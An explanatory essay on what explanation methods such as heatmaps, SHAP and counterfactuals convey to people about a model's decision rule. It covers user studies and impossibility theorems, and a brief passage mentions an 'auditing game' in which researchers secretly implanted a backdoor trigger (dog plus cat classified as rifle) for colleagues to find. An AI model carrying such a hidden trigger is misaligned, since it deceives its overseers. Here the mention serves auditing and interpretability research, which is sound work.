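# What explanation methods can and cannot convey to people about a model's decision rule

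## What it takes to convey a model's decision rule

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort scans into healthy and diseased, or loan applications into approved and refused. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until the outputs match the labels on past examples, so nobody writes the criteria by hand. The model's decision rule is the pattern in the inputs that it relies on to produce its outputs. Explanation methods try to put that pattern into a form a person can learn. Some people want this to check the model, and others because the model may have picked up something about the world that they do not know.

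A model's weights completely determine its decision rule, but a person reading a printout of them would learn almost nothing about that rule. Suppose a bank's small neural network approves applicants whose income is above 40 and whose debt is below 10, both in thousands of dollars. The printout might contain several hundred decimals and include neither 40 nor 10. Different sets of weights can also implement the same rule. Chris Olah observed in the blog post *Visualizing Representations* (2015) that fundamentally similar networks can differ in unimportant ways, for instance when two neurons have swapped places.

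Sometimes the rule is also one nobody would think to look for. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) mention a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might solve such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Models with far fewer parameters need explaining too. A linear regression is just a weighted sum, but Pinto and Paquette (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that its user still has to learn what the coefficients mean and how they interact.

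### One rule, four explanations

The bank's rule is simple enough to show what different kinds of explanation convey. For example, the model approves an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 5.

| Kind of explanation | What the reader sees | What stays unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: a score for each part of the input | Income +0.5, debt +0.5 | Both thresholds, and the fact that neither feature is enough alone |
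| Similar case | An applicant with income 52 and debt 6, also approved | Which of the shared traits mattered, and how far the likeness stretches |
| Counterfactual case: the same input, minimally changed | With a debt of 10, the applicant would get a refusal | That income matters at all |
| Concept-based explanation: a unit larger than the raw inputs, tied to the network's internal activity | "Comfortable finances" counted towards approval | Where comfort begins, and how income and debt combine to produce it |

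(The attribution scores compare the applicant with a refused one, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 15, and share out the difference in output between the two features.)

Every entry in the middle column is true, but a reader who had all of them could still infer the wrong rule, such as "approve if income minus twice the debt is more than 30". That formula gives 40 for both the applicant and the similar case, so it approves both. When the debt rises to 10, it gives exactly 30 and refuses. It also produces the same attribution scores. But for an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 20, the formula gives 60 and approves, while the bank's model refuses. The formula misses that the bank's rule joins its conditions with "and", so a high income cannot make up for a debt of 20.

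All of these are local explanations, meaning that each accounts for one output. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, which takes one sentence for the bank but may take a great many for an image classifier. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggested in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the two serve different needs: a rejected loan applicant wants the reason for that decision, while a scientist studying how galaxies form wants the general pattern. Many methods supply local explanations and leave people to generalise from them. The false formula shows how that can fail even when each explanation is accurate.

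### From model to explanation, from explanation to person

Information can get lost between the model and the explanation, and again between the explanation and the person. Many methods use a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original, and a surrogate that is a weighted sum cannot reproduce the bank's "and" everywhere. Faithfulness is the usual word for how closely an explanation matches what drives the model. The person may also misread the explanation, forget it or infer too much from it.

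Pinto and Paquette treat faithfulness and intelligibility as independent and hold that a useful explanation needs a good measure of both. A model's weights are a completely faithful account of it, but nobody can read them. The sentence "The bank lends to responsible people" is easy to read but conveys almost nothing about the model. Large networks may not have any explanation that is both faithful and intelligible. In the 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reports Olah's belief that people could translate a network into faithful, humanly understandable code, but that the code might be as long as the entire Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. An engineer could read any page of that code but would struggle to keep all of it in mind.

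Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that an explanation's success depends on what the person understands from it as well as on what it contains. Their running example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, so the car drove at 50, and a bump that the software could not detect threw it off course. Someone told only that the car was speeding has to fill in the rest, and people tend to do this using what they know about human drivers. Jacovi and colleagues cite research in which both laypeople and computer-science students did this.

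Jacovi and colleagues disagree with Pinto and Paquette that faithfulness is necessary, though they consider it useful. In their view, an explanation succeeds if the person's picture of the model stays free of contradictions as they see more of the model's behaviour. This is a sensible standard for everyday explanation between people, who rarely get to verify each other's accounts. When the aim is to convey a decision rule, the standard depends heavily on which further cases the person sees. A reader who believes the rule is "income minus twice the debt" meets no contradiction as long as that formula and the bank's rule give the same decision for every applicant the reader sees. A single applicant for whom the decisions differ, such as the one with an income of 100 and a debt of 20, is enough to expose the mistake.

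### Predicting the model as a test of understanding

If understanding a rule means being able to apply it, a natural test is to have people predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two forms of this test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and says what would have to change to produce a different output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reversed the second task because creative answers are laborious to collect. Its participants saw an altered input and predicted the model's output. Below, "counterfactual simulation" refers to this later form.

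An explanation often gives away the output it explains, so in the forward task Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test examples. They measured each participant's accuracy on the same items before and after seeing the explanations, so that any gain would come from the explanations. They also balanced the items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that participants couldn't score well by giving the true answer and ignoring the model.

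With these controls in place, most of the benefit disappeared. The study tested five methods on two tasks, judging whether a film review was positive and judging from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000. It collected 2,166 predictions from trained undergraduates in 39 test sessions. LIME, which fits a small weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. A method that showed the most similar typical case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, from 63%. No other method produced a clear gain on either task or in either kind of test. The margins of error were around nine points or more in each direction, so the study could easily have missed modest benefits from the other methods.

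Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings measure the feeling of understanding and are much easier to collect than predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that they tracked how well participants could predict the system's output. On the film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Participants gave some of their highest ratings to a package that combined several explanations, but the package did not clearly improve their predictions. Similarly, someone who believes the false loan formula has no reason to feel unsure, because the formula is tidy and fits every case they have seen.

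Pinto and Paquette favour simulation tests because a person can score well only if the explanation is faithful and they have understood it. However, a bad score could mean that the explanation was unfaithful or that the person didn't understand it. They describe another difficulty from their own work on a network that identifies students "gaming the system" in algebra software, which means exploiting the software instead of learning from it. Their questionnaire shows a student's actions as a grid of coloured cells, with rows labelled v01 to v24, next to the patterns the network detects. A participant can answer every question correctly by matching cells without knowing what v07 stands for, and so can learn the decision rule without learning anything about students.

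### What a person can learn about the task

That gap between knowing the model and knowing the subject is the starting point of Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They separate three things that a person might come to understand about an input *x*:

- the task's decision boundary, *f*(*x*), which gives the true answer;
- the model's decision boundary, *g*(*x*), which gives the model's answer;
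- the model's error, *z*(*x*), which is 1 where *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) differ and 0 where they agree.

Suppose that applicants repay their loans whenever income is above 40 and debt is below 15 (the true rule, *f*). The bank's model uses the same income cutoff but requires debt below 10 (the model's rule, *g*). It therefore wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants who earn enough and owe at least 10 but less than 15 (the model's errors, *z*). Simulation tests measure how well a person understands *g*. Studies in which people make the final decision with a model's help measure their understanding of *f*, and studies of whether people trust a model at the right moments measure their understanding of *z*. A doctor mostly wants to understand *f*, while a refused applicant may care most about *z*.

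Chen and colleagues' main argument is that existing methods compute an explanation from the model alone, so the explanation can carry information about *g* but nothing about the true answer that the model itself lacks. They also assume that the model's output already makes the best use of what the model has. A person who has no intuitions about the task and can already see the model's answer therefore learns nothing more about *f* or *z* from the explanation, and can do no better than follow the model. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and is sorting texts by topic. Highlighting "basketball" can show the alien that the model associates this string with the sports category, but it cannot help the alien judge whether the model is right.

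People who know something about the task are better able to spot a model's errors. They may see that the model uses information it should not, such as race in predicting reoffending, or that it has a relationship the wrong way round, and either is a reason to suspect an error. On this account, a person and a model working together can outperform each of them alone only if the person has knowledge that the model lacks. The same reasoning applies to debugging, where developers usually know the right answers already and need only an explanation of *g* to find *z*.

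The proof assumes a person with no relevant knowledge and covers one case at a time, with the model's answer in view. It does not cover a learner who studies a good model's rule and later has to work without the model. In their discussion of global understanding, Chen and colleagues allow that people can improve their grasp of the task by learning from a model's answers, though without intuitions of their own they cannot get beyond what the model knows. People could still learn a great deal this way when the model is much better than they are.

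Chen and colleagues' experiment tests a narrower point, that intuitions change how people respond to explanations. The 242 participants guessed from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000, and they saw a prediction and a highlighted feature. The researchers had made up both the predictions and the highlights. For 106 participants, the features were labelled only "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of the intuitions they could have used. These participants agreed with the prediction 71% of the time, against 54% for the others. Among the 70 who expected income to rise with both features and education to matter more, agreement was 91% when the explanation fitted those expectations and 84% when the same predictions came with an explanation that did not. When the prediction ran against expectations, agreement fell to between 22% and 25%. The explanation therefore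 affected agreement, but much less than the prediction did. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, and Chen and colleagues say it does not directly test their theorems.

### Auditing a model and learning from it

One aim of explanation is to show an auditor where *g* departs from some standard, such as the true answers or a law against discrimination. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* compares this to a "mulligan", a golfer's free second shot, because developers who inspect a model before release and find that it has learned the wrong thing can discard it and train another. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it classified any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a colleague had to find the alteration without looking at the network's mistakes.

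The other aim is to learn about *f* by way of *g*. Olah's *Visualizing Representations* compares a neural network to a telescope: looking through it teaches you something about the telescope, but the remarkable part is what you learn about the stars. When Olah mapped the internal activity of an English-to-French translation network, he learned something surprising about the network, which grouped sentences mainly by their first word. A similar map of Wikipedia articles showed how much of the encyclopedia is about sport, which is a fact about Wikipedia rather than the network.

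By 2019 the idea was called microscope AI and had a purpose in AI safety. Many safety researchers worry about agents, AI systems that act in the world on their own. As an alternative, Olah proposed training a model only to predict, looking inside it, and letting people act on what they found. Hubinger's post gives the example of using Google Translate as a microscope, which would mean accessing the knowledge of language it contains instead of just getting translations from it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turns this into a two-step procedure. Developers first train a predictive model on the data they want to understand, using interpretability tools to check that it is not pursuing goals of its own. They then use the same kind of tools to extract what the model has learned, and use that to guide human decisions.

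Hubinger's main doubt was whether better-informed people could compete with AI agents. He thought they might for a small number of important decisions, but probably not for work that needs fine motor control or a constant stream of minor choices. Olah also thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. In their 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues define microscope AI simply as the use of interpretability to discover knowledge, and competition with agents is no longer part of the definition. They list cases where researchers have already done this, such as teaching chess concepts to grandmasters and finding previously unknown visual features that predict protein expression in immune cells. Most scientists cannot yet do the same, they add, because the work takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself.

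Auditing a model and learning from it require different tests. Researchers can test an auditor's understanding by asking the auditor to predict the model's outputs or find its errors. To test whether someone has learned from a model, they have to remove the model and compare the person's own answers with the correct ones.

They also call for different reactions to surprise. Pinto and Paquette regard a faithful explanation that clashes with human intuition as evidence of a fault in the model, which may have fitted noise in its training data. That policy is reasonable for an auditor, but someone hoping to learn from the model would discard discoveries along with faults. Chen and colleagues discuss a model for spotting fake hotel reviews in which the word "Chicago" was an important sign of a fake, and they offer two reasons. The fakes in the dataset came from paid writers who were assigned hotels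 in Chicago, which would make the word a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data without any real connection to it. But people who invent a hotel stay are also less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood, which would make the word a real sign of lying. The explanation highlights the same word in both cases, so a reader needs to know how the researchers collected the reviews to judge how much each reason contributes.

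## A 200-person test of correct and incorrect heatmaps

When a person fails to predict a model's output from its explanations, the explanations may have been unfaithful or the person may have misunderstood them. It is hard to tell which with a trained network, because nobody has a separate record of its decision rule to check the explanations against. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by making up the rule. They showed 200 people curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes, but the researchers had assigned the classes themselves. They therefore knew what a correct explanation looked like and could produce others that were wrong by a chosen amount.

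Each curve was a line of 200 points. Most of it was a random walk, in which every point lies a small random step above or below the last. Somewhere in each curve, the researchers added a 30-point-wide peak for class A or valley for class B. Random walks also produce peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to pick out by eye.

A heatmap over the curve marked where the added feature was. One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlight left or right so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region. Participants guessed the class of 20 curves, learning after each guess what "the AI" had decided, and then guessed 20 more without feedback. The heatmap stayed on the screen throughout, so the test measured whether people could use a heatmap to work out the class, which is easier than predicting a model's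 decision without help.

### Where to look, but not what to look for

Even a perfectly placed heatmap contained no information about the class. The researchers positioned both peaks and valleys at random, so the highlights for the two classes looked alike. Participants who saw only the coloured bands, without the curves, would be right half the time no matter how many examples they studied. The heatmap narrowed the search from 200 points to about 30, but participants still had to work out from the feedback what those points had in common in class A and how they differed in class B.

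Baer and colleagues could leave their heatmaps visible during the test because the position of the highlight did not reveal the answer. If the heatmaps had used one colour for "evidence for A" and another for "evidence for B", people could have read the answer from the colour. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case, an "explanation" that highlights the first word of a text whenever the model chooses one class and the second word whenever it chooses the other. Anyone who spotted the code could predict the model's choices perfectly without knowing anything about its rule.

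### How much a misplaced highlight matters

| Overlap with the true region | Approximate shift of the highlight | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Named the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 4–5 points | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 9 points | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 13–14 points | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so moving the highlight by nine points on a 200-point curve removed most of the benefit. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a drop of 0.10, or two extra mistakes in 20, would count as meaningful. The observed drop was 0.066, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017, so a small error in the heatmap might reduce accuracy by a meaningful amount or not at all.

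Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further drop of 0.10, and they interpret the overall pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. The result between 70% and 55% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because accuracy at 70% was already within five percentage points of chance and had almost no room to fall.

Highlights that still covered most of the feature were of little use. At 55%, the highlight's edge falls near the tip of the peak or valley (if these are roughly symmetrical), so the highlight contains mostly a slope. A falling slope could be the right side of a peak or the left side of a valley. This ambiguity can't fully explain the result, because at 70% the tip is still inside the highlight. Participants in that group also had to discover the rule from examples in which almost a third of the highlighted stretch was irrelevant, and they may never have done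 so. During training, only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose reliably above chance on average, and it did so by the seventh curve.

The averages don't show the split between people who learned the rule and people who didn't. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, and many of the others stayed near chance. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 15 right. Worse heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who learned the rule at all. The rule fits in one sentence, and all of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Baer and colleagues could not explain why so many failed even with fully correct heatmaps and feedback on 20 examples.

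### Predicting the rule and stating it

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders compared the answers with the true rule and counted an answer as correct if it mentioned local peaks or troughs. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the rule. Nine named something else, and two reported no pattern.

These 11 people had learned something that worked. Someone guessing at random has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right out of 20, so we would expect fewer than one high score among 51 such people. Some may have come to associate a certain shape under the highlight with a certain class, much as people recognise a face they could not describe. Others may have had the right idea but lacked the words for it. A person who wrote about an upward "trend" might have been looking at the rising side of a peak, and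 the coders would have marked the answer as wrong.

Stating the rule predicted being able to apply it better than applying it predicted being able to state it. With correct heatmaps, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule also scored at least 0.8, but at 85% overlap, only 8 of the 17 who named it did. The coding was generous in places, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. The coders also initially disagreed on 27 of the 200 answers.

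An auditor who can predict a lending model's decisions but cannot say what the model relies on has no way to compare its rule with the law or explain it to a colleague. That auditor would still get full marks on prediction tests like those in the previous section.

Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to either ability. In the group with correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, 37% still agreed, or about 18 people, although only two of them could name the rule and nobody had scored above 0.75. Ratings and accuracy were weakly to moderately correlated when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly unrelated otherwise. Users of a real system do not know how correct its explanations are, so they cannot know whether to trust their feeling of having understood them.

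### How readers fill in the rest

The explanations did not specify what to look for, and most participants answered incorrectly. Across all four groups, 126 of the 200 participants named an incorrect characteristic, such as the curve's overall trend, how much it varied or where the highlight was. Another 37 reported no pattern or described only the heatmap.

Jacovi and colleagues had predicted this kind of mistake. On their account, a feature attribution identifies a part of the input that affected the output, but it does not show how the model represents that part or what replacement would change the output. In their example, a model classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and "Mexican" is highlighted. One reader may think the nationality matters and imagine "Indian" in its place, while another may think the kind of food matters and imagine "fish". The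 highlight fits both ideas, and a reader who picks the wrong one will only find out when the model does something unexpected.

In the curve experiment, the missing alternative to a peak was a valley. Someone who assumed it was a flat stretch would look at how much the curve varied, but curves in both classes varied a lot. Feedback should expose this mistake, but the random walk makes it easy to blame a wrong guess on noise, and 20 curves give few chances to try another idea.

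People can also misread the highlighting itself. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), crowdworkers judged how important each word in a sentence had been to a model. Although the highlighting showed them each word's importance, their judgements varied with word length, sentence length and how many examples they had already seen.

### Earlier tests on real models

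Before 2026, researchers had mostly run prediction tests on trained models, with discouraging results. One item from Hase and Bansal's study shows why highlights and similar explanations can fail. A network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its output after "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". The correct answer was negative. A method called Anchor, which looks for a condition under which the output rarely changes, had returned the single word "bittersweet". The new sentence did not contain that word, so the explanation did not apply to it. LIME had given all its chosen words tiny weights, which suggested that the changes would not matter. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

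Some participants in the forward test also said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 explained examples, which they could not look back at.

Pruthi and colleagues gave people more examples and added a control group that saw random highlights. Thirty crowdworkers each saw 40 film reviews with highlighted words, then predicted the model's output for 20 reviews without highlights. Accuracy was 68% for people who had seen LIME's highlights and 69% for those who had seen attention highlights, which come from the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words. The control group scored 75%. With ten people in each group, none of the differences was statistically significant, so the result is no reason to think that random highlights are better, but the real ones had no visible benefit.

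The same researchers also trained neural networks to imitate the model, and some of the highlights helped these networks. With 1,000 examples, attention highlights raised one network's accuracy from 91.5% to 93.9%, while accuracy with LIME's highlights was 91.3%. The attention highlights therefore contained usable information about the model, but perhaps not in a form that people could extract from 40 reviews.

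A placebo control is just as useful when the task is something other than prediction. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people which of two models would estimate Airbnb prices more accurately. Bar charts showed how important each feature was to each model, except that a placebo group saw random bars. The placebo group chose correctly 54.8% of the time, and the best group, which saw scores from a popular attribution method called SHAP, did so 61.6% of the time. SHAP's advantage was only about seven percentage points over the placebo, compared with almost 12 over random guessing.

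On a version of the data with extra features, participants who saw random bars answered correctly 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they ignored the bars and chose the model with the smaller displayed error, which would have been right in six cases out of ten. Another group saw the actual weights of a simple linear model, which are faithful by definition, and chose correctly only 46.7% of the time on the same data.

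*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the film-review study, let 173 participants experiment with models that detect fake hotel reviews. Participants could edit a review and watch the model's confidence change, but no explanation clearly improved their predictions of the model's output. Participants also tried to change the model's answer by editing new reviews, this time with the explanations hidden. When the model was a neural network, those who had seen no explanations succeeded on 12% of reviews, and those who had seen LIME's highlights succeeded on 8%. The most successful group, at 32%, had seen highlights from a weighted-sum surrogate of the network and a list of the 20 words that the surrogate associated most strongly with each class.

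Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations and use them without knowing how all the factors combine. Their participants could shift the model's output in a chosen direction but were poor at predicting it. In contrast, some of Baer and colleagues' participants could predict the supposed AI's output but couldn't describe what it did.

### What a made-up classifier can settle

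In the earlier studies, the highlights may well have been inaccurate, in addition to any mistakes readers made in interpreting them. Pruthi and colleagues compared the top 10% of words chosen by LIME with the top 10% chosen by attention and found an overlap of only 15%, when random choice would give 10%. It is very unlikely that both methods were right about which words mattered most.

Baer and colleagues found that people did much better with correct heatmaps than with ones shifted by nine points, so faithfulness matters. But unfaithful heatmaps cannot be the only obstacle, because more than half of the participants given correct heatmaps still scored below 0.8.

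The experiment achieved this control by using no trained model, which limits what it can show. Real attributions may be scattered or biased in ways that a shifted band does not imitate, and different decision rules can receive identical attribution scores, as the bank's rule and the false loan formula did. The supposed AI was also never wrong, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the curves. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would notice a model relying on a spurious feature, or whether explanations would lead them to trust its wrong predictions. It also tested only one simple rule. Because every participant saw some kind of heatmap, the results don't show whether the badly placed ones were useless or worse than having no heatmap.

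An earlier study of real image classifiers, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), did include people who saw no explanations. Participants learned from 15 images and then predicted the model's output on new ones. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background. After the last training session, people without heatmaps predicted its output correctly 63% of the time, and people with the best heatmaps did so 84% of the time. Heatmaps also helped with a classifier that sorted leaves into two plant families. For a third classifier, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes, none of the six heatmap methods helped.

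Standard faithfulness scores did not predict which heatmaps would be useful. The visual similarity between the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor. Snow is easy to tell from grass, so knowing where to look is nearly enough. But if the highlight falls on a fox's ear, the viewer still has to work out whether the model relies on the ear's width, its outline or something else.

Explanations can also state the missing part, as a threshold or a weight. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared these two formats in a study of 340 participants, using small networks that classified wines and mushrooms from six attributes each. Weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and a decision tree of if-then rules helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes had nonlinear effects. People could follow the tree while it was in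 front of them, but predicted much less accurately when they had to recall it.

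## Different decision rules with the same attribution scores

The bank's rule and the false formula "income minus twice the debt" give the approved applicant the same attribution scores, although they disagree about other applicants. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most widely used attribution methods, cannot avoid such coincidences. When models are about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, two of them can have identical scores for an input and still respond in opposite ways when that input changes slightly. This happens because of how the two methods calculate their scores.

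### How SHAP and integrated gradients work

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a baseline, another input used for comparison. Suppose the baseline is the refused applicant (income 30, debt 15), and we change its features one at a time to those of the approved applicant (income 50, debt 5). If income changes first, the application is still refused because a debt of 15 is too high. Changing the debt then leads to approval, so debt gets all the credit. In the opposite order, income gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets +0.5.

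With more features, SHAP averages over every possible order. It also usually replaces the single baseline with many inputs from the training data. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in a set *S* keep their values from the input and all the others take values from a randomly chosen training example. The score of feature *j*, out of *p* features, is

φⱼ = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

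The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *j*, and *w*(*S*) is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. A model with 20 features has more than 500,000 such sets, so software often estimates the sum from a sample.

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline *b*, such as an all-black image, to the input *x*. At each point on the line it takes the slope of the output with respect to feature *j*, meaning how fast the output would change if only that feature changed. The score is the average slope multiplied by the distance the feature travels:

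φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Suppose a model multiplies two features that each run from 0 to 1, which makes a smooth version of "and". On the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for each feature rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so each feature scores +0.5. This method would fail on the bank's own rule because its output is flat except for sudden jumps, so the slopes are zero and both features score 0.

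### Completeness and linearity

In the SHAP example and the multiplication example, the scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much the output changed. This property is called completeness. For a model *f*, an input *x* and a baseline input *X* (chosen at random if there are several), it requires that

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where E stands for the average. SHAP always has this property. Integrated gradients has it for models without sudden jumps, subject to some further conditions on smoothness.

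Linearity applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature, *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ). It requires each feature to get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Both properties sound reasonable, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that people commonly consider methods that have them more reliable. But together they completely determine the scores of any model of this additive kind:

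φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

The score compares the function's value at the input with its average value over the baseline. It does not depend on whether the function is rising or falling at the input.

### A rising model and a falling model

Consider two models with a single feature *x* that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. (In this section, *f* and *g* are both models. In Chen and colleagues' notation, *f* was the true answer.)

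- *f*(*x*) = *x*
- *g*(*x*) = 0.25 when *x* is below 0.5, and 1.5 − *x* when *x* is 0.5 or more

| Model | Average output | Output at *x* = 0.75 | SHAP score at *x* = 0.75 | Output at *x* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.85 |
| *g* | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.65 |

The average of *g* is 0.5 because *g* is 0.25 over the lower half of the range and averages 0.75 over the upper half, where it falls from 1 to 0.5.

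Someone at *x* = 0.75 who wants a higher output should raise *x* if the model is *f* and lower it if the model is *g*. The score is +0.25 for both models. If an adviser who sees only that score recommends raising *x* with probability *q* and lowering it otherwise, the advice is right with probability *q* for *f* and 1 − *q* for *g*. These probabilities average to 1/2 whatever *q* is, so on average across the two models, the adviser does no better than one who ignores the score and tosses a coin.

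This version of the example works only for SHAP, because *g* jumps at 0.5. A version that also works for integrated gradients replaces *g* with a model that is 0 below 0.25, rises along the line 4*x* − 1 until 0.5, and then falls along 1.5 − *x* as before. The new *g* still averages 0.5 and still outputs 0.75 at *x* = 0.75, so both methods give it +0.25 when the baselines cover the whole range. If integrated gradients uses the single baseline *x* = 0 instead, *f* and the new *g* both score +0.75.

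A score of zero is just as easy to misread. At *x* = 0.5, the SHAP score for the model *f* is 0 because the model's output equals its average, but the output is as sensitive to *x* there as anywhere else. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of eligibility for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

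### The theorem and why it holds

The general result covers any question about how a model responds when feature *j* moves by up to some distance δ from its current value. Let *F*₀ be the models that respond in one particular way, such as rising, and *F*₁ the models that respond in another, such as falling. A reader looks at the scores and decides which group the model belongs to, perhaps with some randomness. Specificity is the reader's chance of being right about a model in *F*₀, taking whichever model in the group is hardest. Sensitivity is the same for *F*₁. For any attribution method that is complete and linear, and any way of reading its scores,

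specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Guessing already achieves a sum of 1.

The theorem applies when the feature can vary continuously around its current value and some of the baseline lies nearby but more than δ away. The class of possible models must also include models that respond in either of the two ways near the input and follow straight lines further out. Neural networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, meet this model requirement at modest sizes because they are made of straight pieces.

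The theorem holds because we can change a model's score without changing the model near the input. We can take a model that rises near the input and attach a straight line further away. Tilting the line up or down changes the model's average output over the baseline but not its output near the input. Since the score is the output at the input minus that average, the right tilt can produce any score. We can therefore give the same score to a model that falls near the input. The reader sees identical scores for the two models and has to treat them identically. Conversely, tilting the line in two different ways from the same starting model produces two models that agree everywhere near the input but have different scores.

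Any short summary of a complicated model also fits other models, so some models will inevitably share the same scores. The theorem is more serious because, for any question a reader might have about the model's response near the input, there are two models with the same scores and different answers. Many participants in Baer and colleagues' heatmap study failed to use information they were shown, but here the scores do not contain the information, so reading them more carefully would not help.

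### What happened with trained networks

A trained network might rarely resemble the awkward models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of shellfish, and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the model's output. This gave them the true answers to two questions: whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

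Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the answers little better than chance in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input, such as the plain slope or LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance. The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it may seem, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people usually read a heatmap by region.

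How the researchers read the scores also matters. When asked whether to raise or lower a feature, they predicted that raising it would help if its score was above some threshold. Some published work uses the scores this way, but the rule can fail even on very simple models. At *x* = 0.25, the model *f*(*x*) = *x* has a SHAP score of −0.25, even though raising *x* would help. The score is negative only because the input is below average. A reader who knew that the model was linear could divide −0.25 by the input's difference from the average, also −0.25, and recover the slope of 1.

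The experiments on this question therefore test a common shortcut for reading the scores, and a better reading might have done better. The shortcut may also explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with each feature's average as the baseline than with its minimum, because inputs often lie below the average but hardly ever below the minimum. This criticism doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of reading the scores and uses the same input and baseline for *f* and *g*.

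### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to find it out. One extra query at *x* = 0.8 distinguishes *f* from *g*, because *f* gives 0.8 and *g* gives 0.7.

A few queries could miss a narrow spike in the output. But if the output can change only so fast, and that limit is known, a large change cannot fit into an arbitrarily small gap between queries, so enough queries will find it. A handful of queries may be enough for a single feature, but the number grows exponentially when several features can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a small but meaningful effect more than 90% of the time. Detecting an effect that appears only at the edge of the range could take many more.

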